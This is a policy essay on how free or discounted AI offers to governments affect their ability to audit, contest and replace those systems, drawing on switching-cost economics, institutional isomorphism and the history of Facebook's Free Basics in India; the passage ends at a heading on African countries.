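# How donated AI affects a government's ability to audit, contest and replace it

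## What donated AI is and what a government needs in order to leave it

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month for US federal, state, local and tribal governments and halved their usage charges. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the offer runs for several years under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys goods and services for the federal government.

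Donated AI is an AI system, a licence or a block of usage credits that a government receives free, or at a token price, from the system's maker or with the maker's support. Most of these offers concern large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise files, draft letters and write software. A ministry with a small budget can gain a good deal from such an offer, because it can give its staff tools without waiting for a budget line and find out what the tools are good for before it pays for anything. Any difficulty comes later, when the ministry wants to check how well the system works, object to something in it, or replace it.

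### The forms a gift takes

A free licence removes the fee per user, but a government may still have to pay for usage. Under the September offer, agencies still pay half price for what they use, so the cost rises with each task they give the system. A nominal price has much the same effect as a free licence but leaves an ordinary contract in place. In 2025, for example, OpenAI charged each participating US federal agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. Usage credits are prepaid allowances that a government can spend only on one company's models. Free training often comes with credits, as in Rwanda's 2026 agreement with the AI company Anthropic.

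A firm or a foundation may also make a grant partly in credits. If $600,000 of a $1 million grant consists of credits, the recipient has $400,000 to spend where it likes. The credits resemble tied aid, which a country must spend on goods or services from the donor's own country. Universities already receive gifts of this kind. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that cloud credits give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but that reliance on a few providers may also steer their research towards topics that suit those providers' platforms.

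Many offers fall near the edge of the definition. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40% discount on its Claude models for all levels of US government, with no minimum spend, which makes the offer a discounted sale. Anthropic estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, agencies would still pay the company about $1.5 billion. An offer in Malta is harder to classify. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Maltese citizens who finish an AI course written by the University of Malta would get a year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version, at no cost to them. The announcement leaves open whether the Maltese state pays for the accounts. If it pays close to the normal price, the programme is a public purchase, even though citizens receive it as a gift.

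Other agreements contain no gift yet. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding. According to OpenAI, Chile signed one with the company in November 2026, covering AI in public administration, civil servants' skills and help for startups. Kenya signed a similar joint declaration with Anthropic on 22 September 2026. According to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), it is a general framework under which individual ministries can work out their own programmes with the company, and Kenyan law will govern any government data those programmes use. Kenya signed two cooperation papers on AI in New York that week, and neither commits any money (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*). The terms that would matter most to a Kenyan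 ministry in three years, such as the price after a free period or the right to export data, will therefore have to come from later agreements.

### Audit, contest, switch

Auditing a system means obtaining and judging evidence of how it performs in use, independently of the supplier. For example, a health ministry audits a medical chatbot when its own staff, or a university working for it, put several hundred real patients' questions to the chatbot and have local doctors mark the answers. Reading the supplier's own test results is not an audit. Contesting means getting an error corrected, a term of the agreement changed or a system stopped, through negotiation, a regulator, a parliament or a court. Switching means moving to another supplier, or to none, without losing the service or its data. Oversight capacity is the combined ability to audit, contest and switch.

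The development economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people dissatisfied with a firm or organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain to those in charge, which he called voice. In these terms, switching away from donated AI is exit and contesting it is voice. Hirschman was trying to explain why the Nigerian railways kept losing freight to lorries but did not improve. He thought the lorries were part of the reason, because the shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to them. Their departure did not hurt the railway much either, because the public treasury covered its losses.

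A government's threat to leave influences a supplier only if the supplier would lose something. When a ministry gives up a free licence, the supplier loses no current revenue, only the income it hoped to earn later and perhaps some reputation. The ministry's threat to leave is only as strong as those possible losses. This also weakens its complaints, since suppliers take complaints more seriously from customers they could lose to a competitor.

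Hirschman's customers could also see for themselves that the service was getting worse, as a shipper does when goods arrive late. An official in Kigali cannot so easily tell that a chatbot answers less accurately in Kinyarwanda than in English, or that this month's version of the model is worse than last month's, so somebody has to test it. In practice, auditing therefore comes before contesting or replacing, although a government can sometimes contest a contract or a breach of data protection law without knowing how the model performs.

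### Capacity belongs to a task

A low-capacity state lacks the staff, money or legal powers for a given task, so a country can have low capacity for one task and not for another. Kenya, for example, has real capacity to contest. In October 2021 its High Court ruled the rollout of the Huduma card, a digital identity card, unlawful because the state had not first assessed the risks to personal data. Rwanda has had a data protection law since 2021, with a national cyber security authority to supervise it. These laws and institutions do not supply people who can test a language model. Capital FM Kenya reports that Kenya's declaration with Anthropic recognises a need to strengthen African capacity to evaluate advanced AI systems.

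General measures of digital government do not capture this distinction. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index scores nearly 200 economies on their core government systems, online services, digital contact with citizens, and the laws, skills and institutions behind these. It relies heavily on data that governments report about themselves. A country can score well by having a payments system, a service portal and a digital strategy, and whether anyone in its government could design a test for an AI model has little effect on its score.

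The effects of a shortage of such people are easier to see in aid and conservation bodies, which also run on small technical teams and outside money. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 people who lead or manage AI work, most of them at international NGOs and none at a national government. Nine described depending considerably on outside AI companies. Three of the nine attributed this to a lack of in-house expertise together with donors' procurement rules, which kept them from exploring other suppliers. Non-specialists often end up judging the tools, and one respondent could not attract qualified AI engineers. Some organisations were still selective. One turned down ChatGPT because it was not open source, and another preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the data stayed in the organisation's own SharePoint document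 store. Fifteen interviews, eleven of them with environmental groups, cannot show how common any of this is among ministries. A government also has regulators and courts that an NGO lacks, so it should be better able to contest donated AI, but it would probably have similar trouble auditing and switching systems.

### What makes an AI system costly to leave

Switching cost is the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier. It arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller that it would have to repeat for a new one (Klemperer, 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). A government that adopts an AI system makes several such investments, most of them without noticing.

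The most visible obstacles to leaving are integrations, which link the model to the ministry's records, payments and identity systems. Programmers write these links for one supplier's API (application programming interface), the set of commands other programs use to call the model. Another supplier's commands differ, so programmers have to rewrite and retest each link when the ministry switches.

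Prompts are easier to overlook. Staff write standing instructions for the model and adjust them by trial and error until the answers are acceptable. A different model will respond differently to the same instructions, so staff have to adjust them again. This takes less time if the ministry kept a set of test questions with known good answers, because it can then compare the old and new models in a few days. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the replacement is as good, which is one reason a government that never audits finds it hard to switch.

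Data can also be stuck in a form that only one supplier's product can use. To let a chatbot search a ministry's documents, developers commonly have a model convert each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another company's model produces different numbers, so a ministry that switches to it must convert every passage again. The ministry may be unable to export conversation records and staff settings at all. Training in one product's menus is also useless once the product is gone, so a government that can choose what the free training covers has good reason to ask for skills that remain useful, such as spotting a wrong answer or writing a fair test.

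Procurement and security reviews delay the move to a new system. A public tender can take many months, and the old system has to keep running during that time or the service stops. The supplier also knows when its contract ends.

In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, an analysis of business software, Klotz (2026) expects these costs to grow because vendors are building AI assistants and personalisation into their products, which gives customers more to lose by leaving. Marciniak adds that several competing models may run on the same cloud company's machines, so a government could switch models and still depend on that company.

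Free licences tend to make an AI system harder to leave. Offices have little reason to limit their use, so they connect more systems, write more prompts and train more people than they would if each paid for its own accounts. As a result, leaving is hardest just when the free period ends.

### What a supplier can charge at renewal

Vendor lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics, describes how this affects pricing. Buyer and seller are in effect trading a stream of services over many years, but their contract usually covers only the beginning. Suppliers compete hard for new customers with introductory offers, then recover the cost from those customers once leaving has become expensive. Economists call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. It is clearest where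 the seller negotiates a separate price with each buyer, which is how governments usually buy.

Switching costs do not always leave the buyer worse off. In the simplest models, Klemperer explains, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later overcharge, so the buyer pays the same in total as it would have without switching costs. He says the outcome is usually worse for buyers, however. In most models switching costs raise firms' profits, and the limited laboratory evidence he had supported this, though he found little convincing evidence from real markets.

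How large can the overcharge be? Take a government whose free period has just ended and which will need the system for T more years. A rival charges c a year, and moving to the rival costs S, paid once. Leaving therefore costs cT + S over the remaining period. Staying costs pT, where p is the present supplier's yearly price. The government does better to stay so long as pT is no greater than cT + S. Divide both sides by T, and the highest price the supplier can charge without losing the customer is

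p = c + S/T

The second term is the premium that lock-in makes possible.

Suppose supplier A provides its system free for three years, while rival B would charge $200,000 a year from the start. The government needs a system for six years, and moving from A to B at the end of the third year would cost it $900,000. At renewal, A can charge $500,000 a year, which is B's fee plus a third of the cost of moving. Six years with A would then cost $1.5 million, $300,000 more than six years with B. Moving to B after the third year would also cost $1.5 million, made up of $900,000 for the move and $600,000 in fees.

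In general, with G free years followed by T paid ones, A costs cT + S and B costs c(G + T), so A's cost minus B's is S − cG. Here cG is the value of the gift, meaning what the government would otherwise have paid B during the free years, which is $600,000 in this example. If S is greater than that, the gift costs more than it saves. The length of the renewal, T, doesn't affect the difference, because a longer renewal spreads the same total overcharge over more years.

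| Cost of switching (S) | Highest yearly price A can charge | Six years with A | Six years with B | Effect of taking the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1,200,000 | saves $300,000 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | none |
| $900,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 | loses $300,000 |

A supplier can collect the premium in forms other than money. A government that would lose $900,000 by leaving will also put up with a fault, a slow correction or a bad clause on data, as long as the resulting loss is less than $900,000. Switching costs therefore limit a government's ability to contest a system, even if the price never rises.

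### How far the result holds

The example assumes that A and B are equally good and cost the same to install, and that a dollar in year six is worth as much as a dollar in year one. It also assumes that no contract caps A's price, that A charges the most it can, and that B's price stays at $200,000.

The assumption about B matters more than the others. If the government signs with B for only three years, it becomes locked in, and by the same formula B can then charge $500,000 a year. Six years with B would cost $2.1 million, against $1.5 million with A, so the gift is worth its full $600,000. In this model, accepting free AI is a mistake only for a government that could otherwise have got a fixed price for the whole period. A finance ministry with skilled negotiators may manage that, but a small agency that would have signed a short commercial contract on standard terms loses nothing by accepting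 the free AI.

Discounting also favours the gift, but only up to a point. The government saves $200,000 at the start of each of the first three years and faces a cost of $900,000 at the start of the fourth. The gift breaks even only if the government would be willing to borrow at about 22% interest a year. Some governments borrow at rates close to that, and a ministry that cannot borrow at all may reasonably decide the gift is worth taking.

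A will not always charge the maximum, because other governments will be more careful if they see it triple one country's bill. Farrell and Klemperer also note that a firm which must charge old and new customers the same price has to compromise between charging locked-in customers more and attracting new ones. Published API prices for AI models work this way, since a locked-in ministry and a new startup pay the same rate. Licences negotiated for a whole government do not offer this protection.

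When AI models get cheaper, the government's bill falls, but the premium A can charge stays the same unless S falls. If B's price drops to $100,000 by the time of renewal, A's highest price drops to $400,000, and the premium is still $300,000 a year.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's servers, make switching easier. If a government builds on one from the start, several hosting companies can run the same model for it, and it can keep its prompts, its tests and most of its integrations when it changes hosts. But Klotz notes that open models lag behind the best commercial ones, and that a government that runs them itself needs people with the skills to do so.

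The strongest challenge to this calculation is that AI itself could make leaving cheaper. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes coding agents that now plan a change to a program, write the code, run the tests and correct the result over several rounds. Rewriting integrations is this kind of work. Anthropic reports that a developer in one US state used its tools to move nearly 900 API methods to a new framework in two days instead of the planned month. It also reports that an IT director in another state used them to document 12 old code repositories, mapping 467 database tables and flagging 27 risks. Anthropic sells these tools and chose the examples, which cover only the code part of a migration, but the effects are large. If $400,000 of the $900,000 in the worked example is integration work and agents do it for a quarter of the cost, S falls to $600,000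 and the gift breaks even.

The rest of S falls more slowly. A tender takes as long as the law requires, and several thousand clerks still have to learn the new product. In May 2026 Klotz wrote that coding agents were bad at migrating complex old systems, because the rules inside such systems are often undocumented. The documentation work in Anthropic's second example suggests that agents are improving at this. Klotz also argues that an organisation needs a minimum level of in-house skill to build with AI tools, however cheap they become, because someone has to specify the work and check the results. A ministry without such people will have to hire a contractor to supervise the agents, and the contractor's fee adds to S.

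## Why governments copy one another's institutions and technology

In 2026 Rwanda, Malta, Kenya and Chile each made an agreement or launched a programme with OpenAI or Anthropic. The arrangements are similar, although one would expect countries with different incomes, languages and laws to want different things from AI. Switching costs can explain why a government stays with a supplier, but not why these governments started out with similar arrangements. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations in the same line of work come to resemble one another.

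### Three pressures

DiMaggio and Powell gave the best-known explanation in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000). They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force spreading bureaucracy. They called the result institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to become more alike through pressure, imitation and shared professional training. A field is a set of organisations that deal with and watch one another, such as a region's finance ministries and their lenders, consultants and software suppliers.

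Powell (2023), in a Bergen lecture titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, summarised why organisations become alike. Where competition is fierce, the survivors end up alike because they all had to perform well. Where it is weak, organisations may still become alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three conditions holds: they answer to the same formal or informal rules (coercive pressure), success is ambiguous or hard to predict (mimetic pressure), or professionals set standards for them (normative pressure). Governments usually face weak competition, since a ministry that buys a bad records system does not go out of business.

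Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a government depends on for money or permission. Donors, for example, grade how countries manage public money using a common set of criteria, the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability framework. A finance ministry that relies on aid knows which laws, documents and computer systems earn a good grade, so no donor has to order it to adopt them. Mozambique rewrote its finance laws and installed an advanced information system, e-SISTAFE. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) reports that Mozambique then scored higher on the donors' criteria than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. The system also moves money more efficiently than before, so Mozambique had its own reasons to want it.

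Mimetic pressure arises when officials cannot tell which system will work, because copying a country that seems to have succeeded is cheap and easy to defend afterwards. J.P. Singh, a scholar of public policy, writes in Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026) that countries across the developing world are emulating India Stack, India's identity and payments portal. Singh treats this as learning, and it may well be, because officials can study years of Indian experience before they commit. Mimetic pressure better explains copying when officials have no good way to judge the result.

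Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional networks. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes certificate courses with three South African universities, a free online course with more than 1,000 registrants, and a network of policymakers from seven African and Asian countries. People who take the same courses learn the same vocabulary and similar ideas of good policy. The centre puts human rights first, and its teaching may make regulators more demanding. However, Google is a partner in the centre's project to train African data protection authorities and has a commercial interest in how those authorities treat cloud services.

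Powell said in Bergen that coercive isomorphism, part of his own theory, sounds a lot like resource dependence, the idea that organisations do what their funders want. He also asked what happens when the three pressures work against each other. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that the original article never claimed that convergence matters more than divergence. According to Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, many researchers also treated similarity as the cause of diffusion, when it is only a possible result. Two similar AI strategies therefore suggest that something may have spread, but they don't show why it did.

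### Formal structure and daily work

An organisation can copy another's structure without copying what it does. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, posts, programmes and stated goals, from its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt many parts of this structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a properly run organisation. This brings legitimacy, which brings money and some protection when things go wrong.

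General rules can be hard to apply to particular cases. Suppose a ministry requires an official to review every decision an AI system makes, and each clerk then receives 300 decisions a day. Enforcing the rule would stop the work, and withdrawing it would damage the ministry's reputation. Meyer and Rowan call the usual response decoupling, in which the rule stays on paper while the clerks do what they can. A close inspection would then mainly produce a public record of the gap between rule and practice, so their sixth proposition is that such organisations "seek to minimize inspection and evaluation", whether by their own managers or by outsiders. Outside bodies often go along with this, because taking credentials and stated goals at face value is more comfortable than checking them.

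Organisations can decouple in good faith. Staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They thought inspection survives where output is easy to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. The output of an AI tool that transcribes court hearings is easy to judge, because anyone with the recording can check the transcript against it. The advice a chatbot gives farmers or benefit claimants is harder to judge.

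Countries that adopt the same rule can differ widely in how they follow it, as their postal services show. Alberto Chong and other economists sent ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries, all of which had signed a convention requiring them to return such letters within thirty days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within ninety days, while sixteen countries never returned any.

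### Looking like a capable state

Pritchett and colleagues, who study development, used these ideas to explain why some states stay weak through decades of reform. They call it isomorphic mimicry when an organisation adopts the outward form of a capable institution without gaining its function. A public organisation can win support by getting results or by resembling organisations that get results elsewhere. Resemblance is often enough, because the organisation usually has no competitor and funders commonly judge a reform by how well it matches accepted best practice.

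Mozambique's finance reform is again the example closest to AI. The country averaged a B on measures of its laws and procedures and a C on measures of what officials did in practice. Staff in the spending ministries told researchers that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they lacked. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission built a courthouse that was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

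Pritchett and colleagues accept some kinds of copying. A vaccine works much the same way everywhere, so every country should adopt it. Courts, schools and budgets depend on many judgements by local staff, so borrowed designs often fail there. Donated AI includes both kinds. Speech recognition in a widely spoken language transfers fairly well between countries, but a system that helps to decide who gets a disability payment depends on local law, local records and the clerk who reads its advice.

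Their other idea, premature load bearing, means giving a young organisation tasks beyond its capacity. A complicated tax code, for instance, gives each collector so many chances to bend the rules that a weak revenue office may lose what discipline it had. An AI office could be weakened in the same way. If a government sets up a three-person unit and expects it to approve every ministry's AI system in its first year, the unit will have to approve most of them without reviewing them. Ministries will learn that approval means little, and the unit will find it hard to refuse anyone later.

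### How slowly capability grows

The same authors tried to measure how long states take to become capable. For 2008 they took three ratings: the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, a German foundation's score for the efficient use of resources, and the public services part of the Failed States Index. They rescaled each so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 on the World Bank measure, 60 years after independence. Even if it started at the bottom, it had gained only 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. Closing the remaining gap of 7.5 points at that pace would take

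7.5 / 0.025 = 300 years.

The fifteen lowest countries would need 672 years, averaged over the three ratings, and the next fifteen would need 209. This calculation starts every country at the bottom of the scale at independence. A country that already had some capability then has improved more slowly, so it would need even longer.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, set a lower bar for strong capability, a little above Uruguay's level, and used growth rates from 1996 onwards. Only eight of 102 developing countries had strong capability by 2012, four of them small oil states, and capability was declining in seventy.

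The paper presents these figures as arithmetic, not forecasts, and the number of years is much less certain than the direction of change. Côte d'Ivoire needs 164 years on one rating and 600 on another. Dividing by a growth rate close to zero also produces extreme results. Kazakhstan needs 10,820 years, and if its measured growth had been slightly lower, it would never get there. Bangladesh needs 244 years at its own pace but about 100 at the pace of the fastest tenth of countries. The ratings rest largely on opinion, and the World Bank resets its scale every year, so a country can fall on it simply because others rose. According to the paper, a second series without this problem looks even worse.

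A national average also hides big differences between organisations. India has put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars, while surveys in parts of rural India found 48% of teachers absent both before and after a large school reform. Building a team of five to test chatbots is a much smaller task than building a capable state. The estimates give reason to doubt that a whole administration will change during a three-year free licence, but they are weak evidence of how fast one good team could learn.

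### What happens when the offer arrives

When a health ministry is offered free AI, its funders may already want to see digital plans, and sometimes the money and the AI come together. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI, for example, announced Horizons1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI into health care in Rwanda. A ministry that turns down the AI in a package like that may worry about losing the rest, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw it.

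The ministry also has little idea how well the system works in its own clinics, and when a neighbouring country signs, it reasonably takes this as a good sign. But ten earlier signings represent ten tests only if each government ran its own. If one tested and the other nine copied it, there was only one test, and the announcements don't show which happened. Signing alongside others is also safer for the minister, who will not be the only one to explain a failure.

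The supplier then trains ministry staff to write good prompts for its product, and the ministry gradually comes to think of this as AI skill. When the same people later write a tender, they are likely to describe the features they know. Training them to test models would give the ministry a different idea of competence, but the supplier has less reason to offer it.

Finally, the ministry has to show that accepting the offer achieved something, and within a few months it can count accounts, trained staff and published principles. Pritchett and colleagues observed that donors like to measure success by inputs provided and training sessions held, and an AI company has similar reasons to publicise these figures. If the tool disappoints, the evidence would embarrass the ministry, the donor and the supplier, so none of them is eager to collect it.

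### How AI strategies spread

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and found 95 published strategies by the end of 2025, with 30 more in progress. Of the 74 they coded by goals, approaches and principles, 71 include support for national research and 68 include ethical use of AI. The strategies differ much more on human rights goals, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of ethics washing, in which governments adopt ethical language but do little to act on it.

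That pattern fits the theory, since governments agreed on general promises and differed on commitments that would be harder to keep. But the study compares texts, so it doesn't measure decoupling, which is a gap between text and practice. Almost any government that thinks about AI will want some research, so part of the agreement would have arisen without copying.

Regional similarities between AI strategies suggest that governments copy one another, but they don't establish who copied whom. Faveri and Bhasin found that African Union members' strategies match their regional strategy more closely than those of EU or Nordic-Baltic countries match theirs. This could mean that national drafters followed the African Union, but influence may also have run the other way. Rwanda's policy dates from 2023, before the African Union's strategy, and AlgeriaTech (2026), a news site, calls it a de facto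 template for others. Singh's team used a computer to compare the topics of more than 70 strategies. European and Latin American countries formed clusters, China and the United States each stood alone, and the World Bank's approach had much in common with that of many developing countries. Coercive pressure from the Bank as a lender would produce this resemblance, although the Bank may equally have learned from its borrowers.

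Companies also take part in the drafting. *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, an opinion article in The Pan African Review, states that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy. It also says that the German aid agency GIZ, the European Union, the UN's development and education agencies and the philanthropic organisation Luminate supported AI or data governance elsewhere in Africa. The article does not explain what the companies did in Nigeria, which could range from paying for a workshop to proposing text. Governments often consult industry, and a ministry with few specialists may get useful advice this way. Comparing successive drafts, with the names of those who commented, would show whether the companies changed anything that affects them.

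Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, told the news site Techpoint Africa that policies written without the people they are meant to protect may be a greater danger than copying. Mozambique's officials had much the same complaint about their finance system.

Africa shows some signs of decoupling, though none is conclusive. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) reports that Kenya has a billion-dollar budget for its strategy and Senegal has a costed plan, but that both lack strong legal enforcement and public monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia do better, with national councils and measurable milestones. *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy*, by the African internet policy organisation CIPESA, notes that Zimbabwe scored 0 in a 2024 index of responsible AI governance. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) dates the country's strategy to 2026, so the score is a baseline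 and cannot show whether the strategy has failed.

### A prediction about audits

If the theory is right, written principles and strategies should greatly outnumber audits whose results somebody acts on. A government can borrow most of a strategy from its neighbours, finish it in months and show it to funders. An audit needs people who speak the local languages and know the service, it has to be redone when the supplier changes the model, and its results may embarrass those who paid for it. Comparing the 95 strategies with published audits would test this prediction.

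Having more documents than inspections would prove little, because in any new field people write rules before they inspect anything. The theory also makes predictions that are easier to disprove. The gap should persist five or more years after a strategy appears. It should be wider where outside funders paid for the strategy, and wider for advice chatbots than for transcription or translation, where users can see mistakes for themselves. A government that publishes critical audits of its own donated systems and keeps its funders would be evidence against the theory.

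### Other explanations

The simplest alternative to mimicry is that governments accept donated AI because the offers are good. Officials want help with drafting and translation, and the tool is free. Copying a neighbour can also be sensible when testing a tool would cost more than choosing the wrong one. If usefulness drives adoption, governments whose staff have computers and whose languages the model handles well should sign first, and ministries should drop tools that nobody opens. If mimicry drives adoption, signing dates should follow neighbours' announcements and funders' calendars more closely, and ministries should renew licences even when most accounts are idle.

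Governments may also sign in order to impress investors. A signal is informative only if a less serious government would find it expensive to send, and a free agreement costs very little. Kenya's commitment of about $1.14 billion over five years, as reported by AlgeriaTech, is a far stronger signal if the money is spent. Meyer and Rowan noted that conforming organisations find it easier to get loans and investment, so the signalling and legitimacy explanations overlap, and announcements alone cannot show which is right. If investors began to demand test results and audits followed quickly, signalling would look like the better explanation.

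A staff shortage is harder to rule out as the reason governments publish many principles but few audits. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai treats capability as the main explanation for how countries in the Global South govern AI, because it limits their choices. On this view, governments would audit if they could, and they write strategies first because that takes fewer specialists. Richer countries provide one way to test this. If governments with plenty of engineers show the same pattern, a shortage cannot be the whole cause.

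A better test would give some ministries a paid testing team and make others wait a year or two. If the problem was a shortage of staff, the first group should start to publish tests and correct faults. If it was mimicry, the new teams would probably write guidelines and test harmless systems, or have their results ignored. Pritchett and colleagues would expect something like the second outcome, since they regard training individuals as a weak remedy when their organisation has no use for the skill. A mixed result is likely, since a ministry may lack testers partly because nobody has ever asked it for a test.

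## Facebook's Free Basics in India and Africa

Most governments' free AI agreements are too recent for anyone to know how those governments will respond when a system disappoints them or the free period ends. Facebook's Free Basics, which gave mobile phone users a small set of websites without charging for data, has a longer record. India's telecoms regulator banned it about a year after it arrived. In Africa, 32 countries had it at some point, and few people there campaigned against it. Free Basics is only partly comparable to donated AI, because Facebook offered it to citizens, and the state dealt with it as a regulator and didn't need it for any ministry's own work.

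### How the service worked

Zero-rating is a mobile operator's practice of not charging for the data used by chosen services. Many people in poorer countries buy data in small prepaid amounts, so a zero-rated site has a big advantage over others. Facebook began exploiting this in 2010 with Facebook Zero, a free text-only version of its site, which 50 operators launched in 45 countries. *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) recounts that Facebook presented Facebook Zero as a business venture but presented its successor, which began as the Internet.org app in Zambia in July 2014, as philanthropy.

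Customers of the operator Airtel in Zambia could open 13 services without using paid data. These included Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a maternal health site sponsored by Johnson & Johnson, a job site and the Zambian government's app. Airtel charged its usual rate for the rest of the internet. Tanzania, Kenya and Ghana followed within six months.

Facebook ran the platform and at first chose its sites. When critics complained, it opened the platform to any service that met its technical requirements, which it still wrote itself. It also sat between users and every site on the platform, almost as an internet provider does. According to Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and activists, this let Facebook collect metadata on everything people did in the app, such as who visited which site and when, even if they never logged in to Facebook.

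The operator paid for the traffic. At the mobile industry's main trade fair in February 2014, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this was in the operator's interest. He said that most unconnected people stayed offline because data was expensive and because they did not yet know what the internet could do for them. Text-only pages would cost the operator little, he said, and people who got used to them would start to buy data. He reported that tests in the Philippines and Paraguay had raised both subscriptions and usage. His interviewer called the service a "gateway drug". It was an introductory offer of the kind that economists of switching costs describe, except that the operator bore most of the cost instead of Facebook.

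### India, March 2015 to February 2016

When Free Basics arrived, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) was already consulting the public on how to treat internet-based services, so opponents had an official channel for their objections from the start. TRAI opened the consultation in March 2015. According to Gurumurthy and Chami's *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'* (2016), Facebook launched Internet.org in India with the operator Reliance Communications at around the same time. Airtel announced its own zero-rating scheme a month later.

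Opponents called their campaign Save the Internet. They were mostly urban software developers, entrepreneurs, journalists and lawyers, and they based their case on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. They objected that Facebook was choosing which parts of the internet poor people could see, which put Indian start-ups at a disadvantage. They also said the name Internet.org would lead newcomers to think a charity was giving them the whole internet. A comedy group made videos for the campaign, and by the time the consultation closed in April, the regulator had received more than a million emails supporting net neutrality.

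In response, Facebook opened the platform and, in September 2015, renamed the app Free Basics. By then a government committee had recommended that companies not be allowed to sidestep net neutrality, even for ostensibly public purposes.

On 9 December the regulator opened a second consultation, on whether operators could charge different prices for different content, and told Reliance to suspend Free Basics in the meantime. Facebook responded with billboards, television spots and full-page newspaper advertisements, at a reported cost of $44 million. One advertisement featured a farmer called Ganesh who had supposedly doubled his yield using techniques learned on Free Basics. Facebook also sent its Indian users a notification inviting them to send the regulator a pre-written email, and 1.35 million of these emails were sent. The regulator accused the company of turning the consultation into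 a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated poll".

Both camps used mass mailings. Save the Internet had an email tool that let people change the wording, and the operators' association claimed four million supporters in a week by asking people to ring a number and hang up. Gurumurthy and Chami put the total at 2.4 million submissions. The regulator noted that most individual comments did not answer the questions it had asked, so the volume of mail probably did more to show it that the subject mattered politically than to change the argument. Far fewer people sent detailed replies. Gurumurthy and Chami examined 23 rebuttals from the second round and found that 16 opposed differential pricing in any form.

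### What the regulator decided

TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, issued on 8 February, bars mobile and internet operators from charging different prices for data according to its content, or signing contracts that have the same effect. It does not mention Facebook or Free Basics. Operators need an Indian licence to do business, so the regulator could end the service without any power over Facebook. The rules exempt closed networks that don't connect to the internet and cheaper access to emergency services. For up to six months, customers could keep using data packs they had already bought.

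The fine is 50,000 rupees a day, up to a limit of 5 million rupees (then about $74,000) after 100 days. That is a small sum for a telecom operator, so the regulator's power to order an operator to withdraw the tariff mattered much more.

In its memorandum, the regulator accepted that zero-rating might make internet access cheaper and persuade some people to pay for more of it. But most Indians were not yet online, and the regulator thought it risky to let operators decide what those people would see first. It also questioned how a free sample would enable people to pay for data if they were offline because they could not afford it. This objection is fair, but it answers only half of Zuckerberg's argument, since people who have never used the internet may find the money for it after seeing what it offers.

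Some respondents had suggested fuller disclosure of terms as a milder remedy. The regulator replied that internet access is an "experience good", which a buyer can judge only by using it, and that many customers would not understand the disclosures. It also considered examining each tariff separately, as the United States and the European Union did at the time, but rejected this for reasons it took from the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick: operators would not know in advance what was legal, each investigation would take time and money, and companies with large legal budgets would do better than start-ups and users. A flat rule takes much less work to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out whether one site costs more to open than another. This gives regulators with few staff even more reason to prefer one.

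Supporters of zero-rating had told the regulator that there was no evidence of harm. Its order contains no measurements, and the service had run in India for less than a year, so there was little to measure. The order does record a worry that once such pricing had spread, nobody might be able to "quantify, measure or remedy" its effects. India banned the service because of predicted harm, and critics of the ban can reasonably say that some poor people lost a real benefit. Operators may still give away a limited amount of data if customers can use it on any site.

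### Thirty-two African countries

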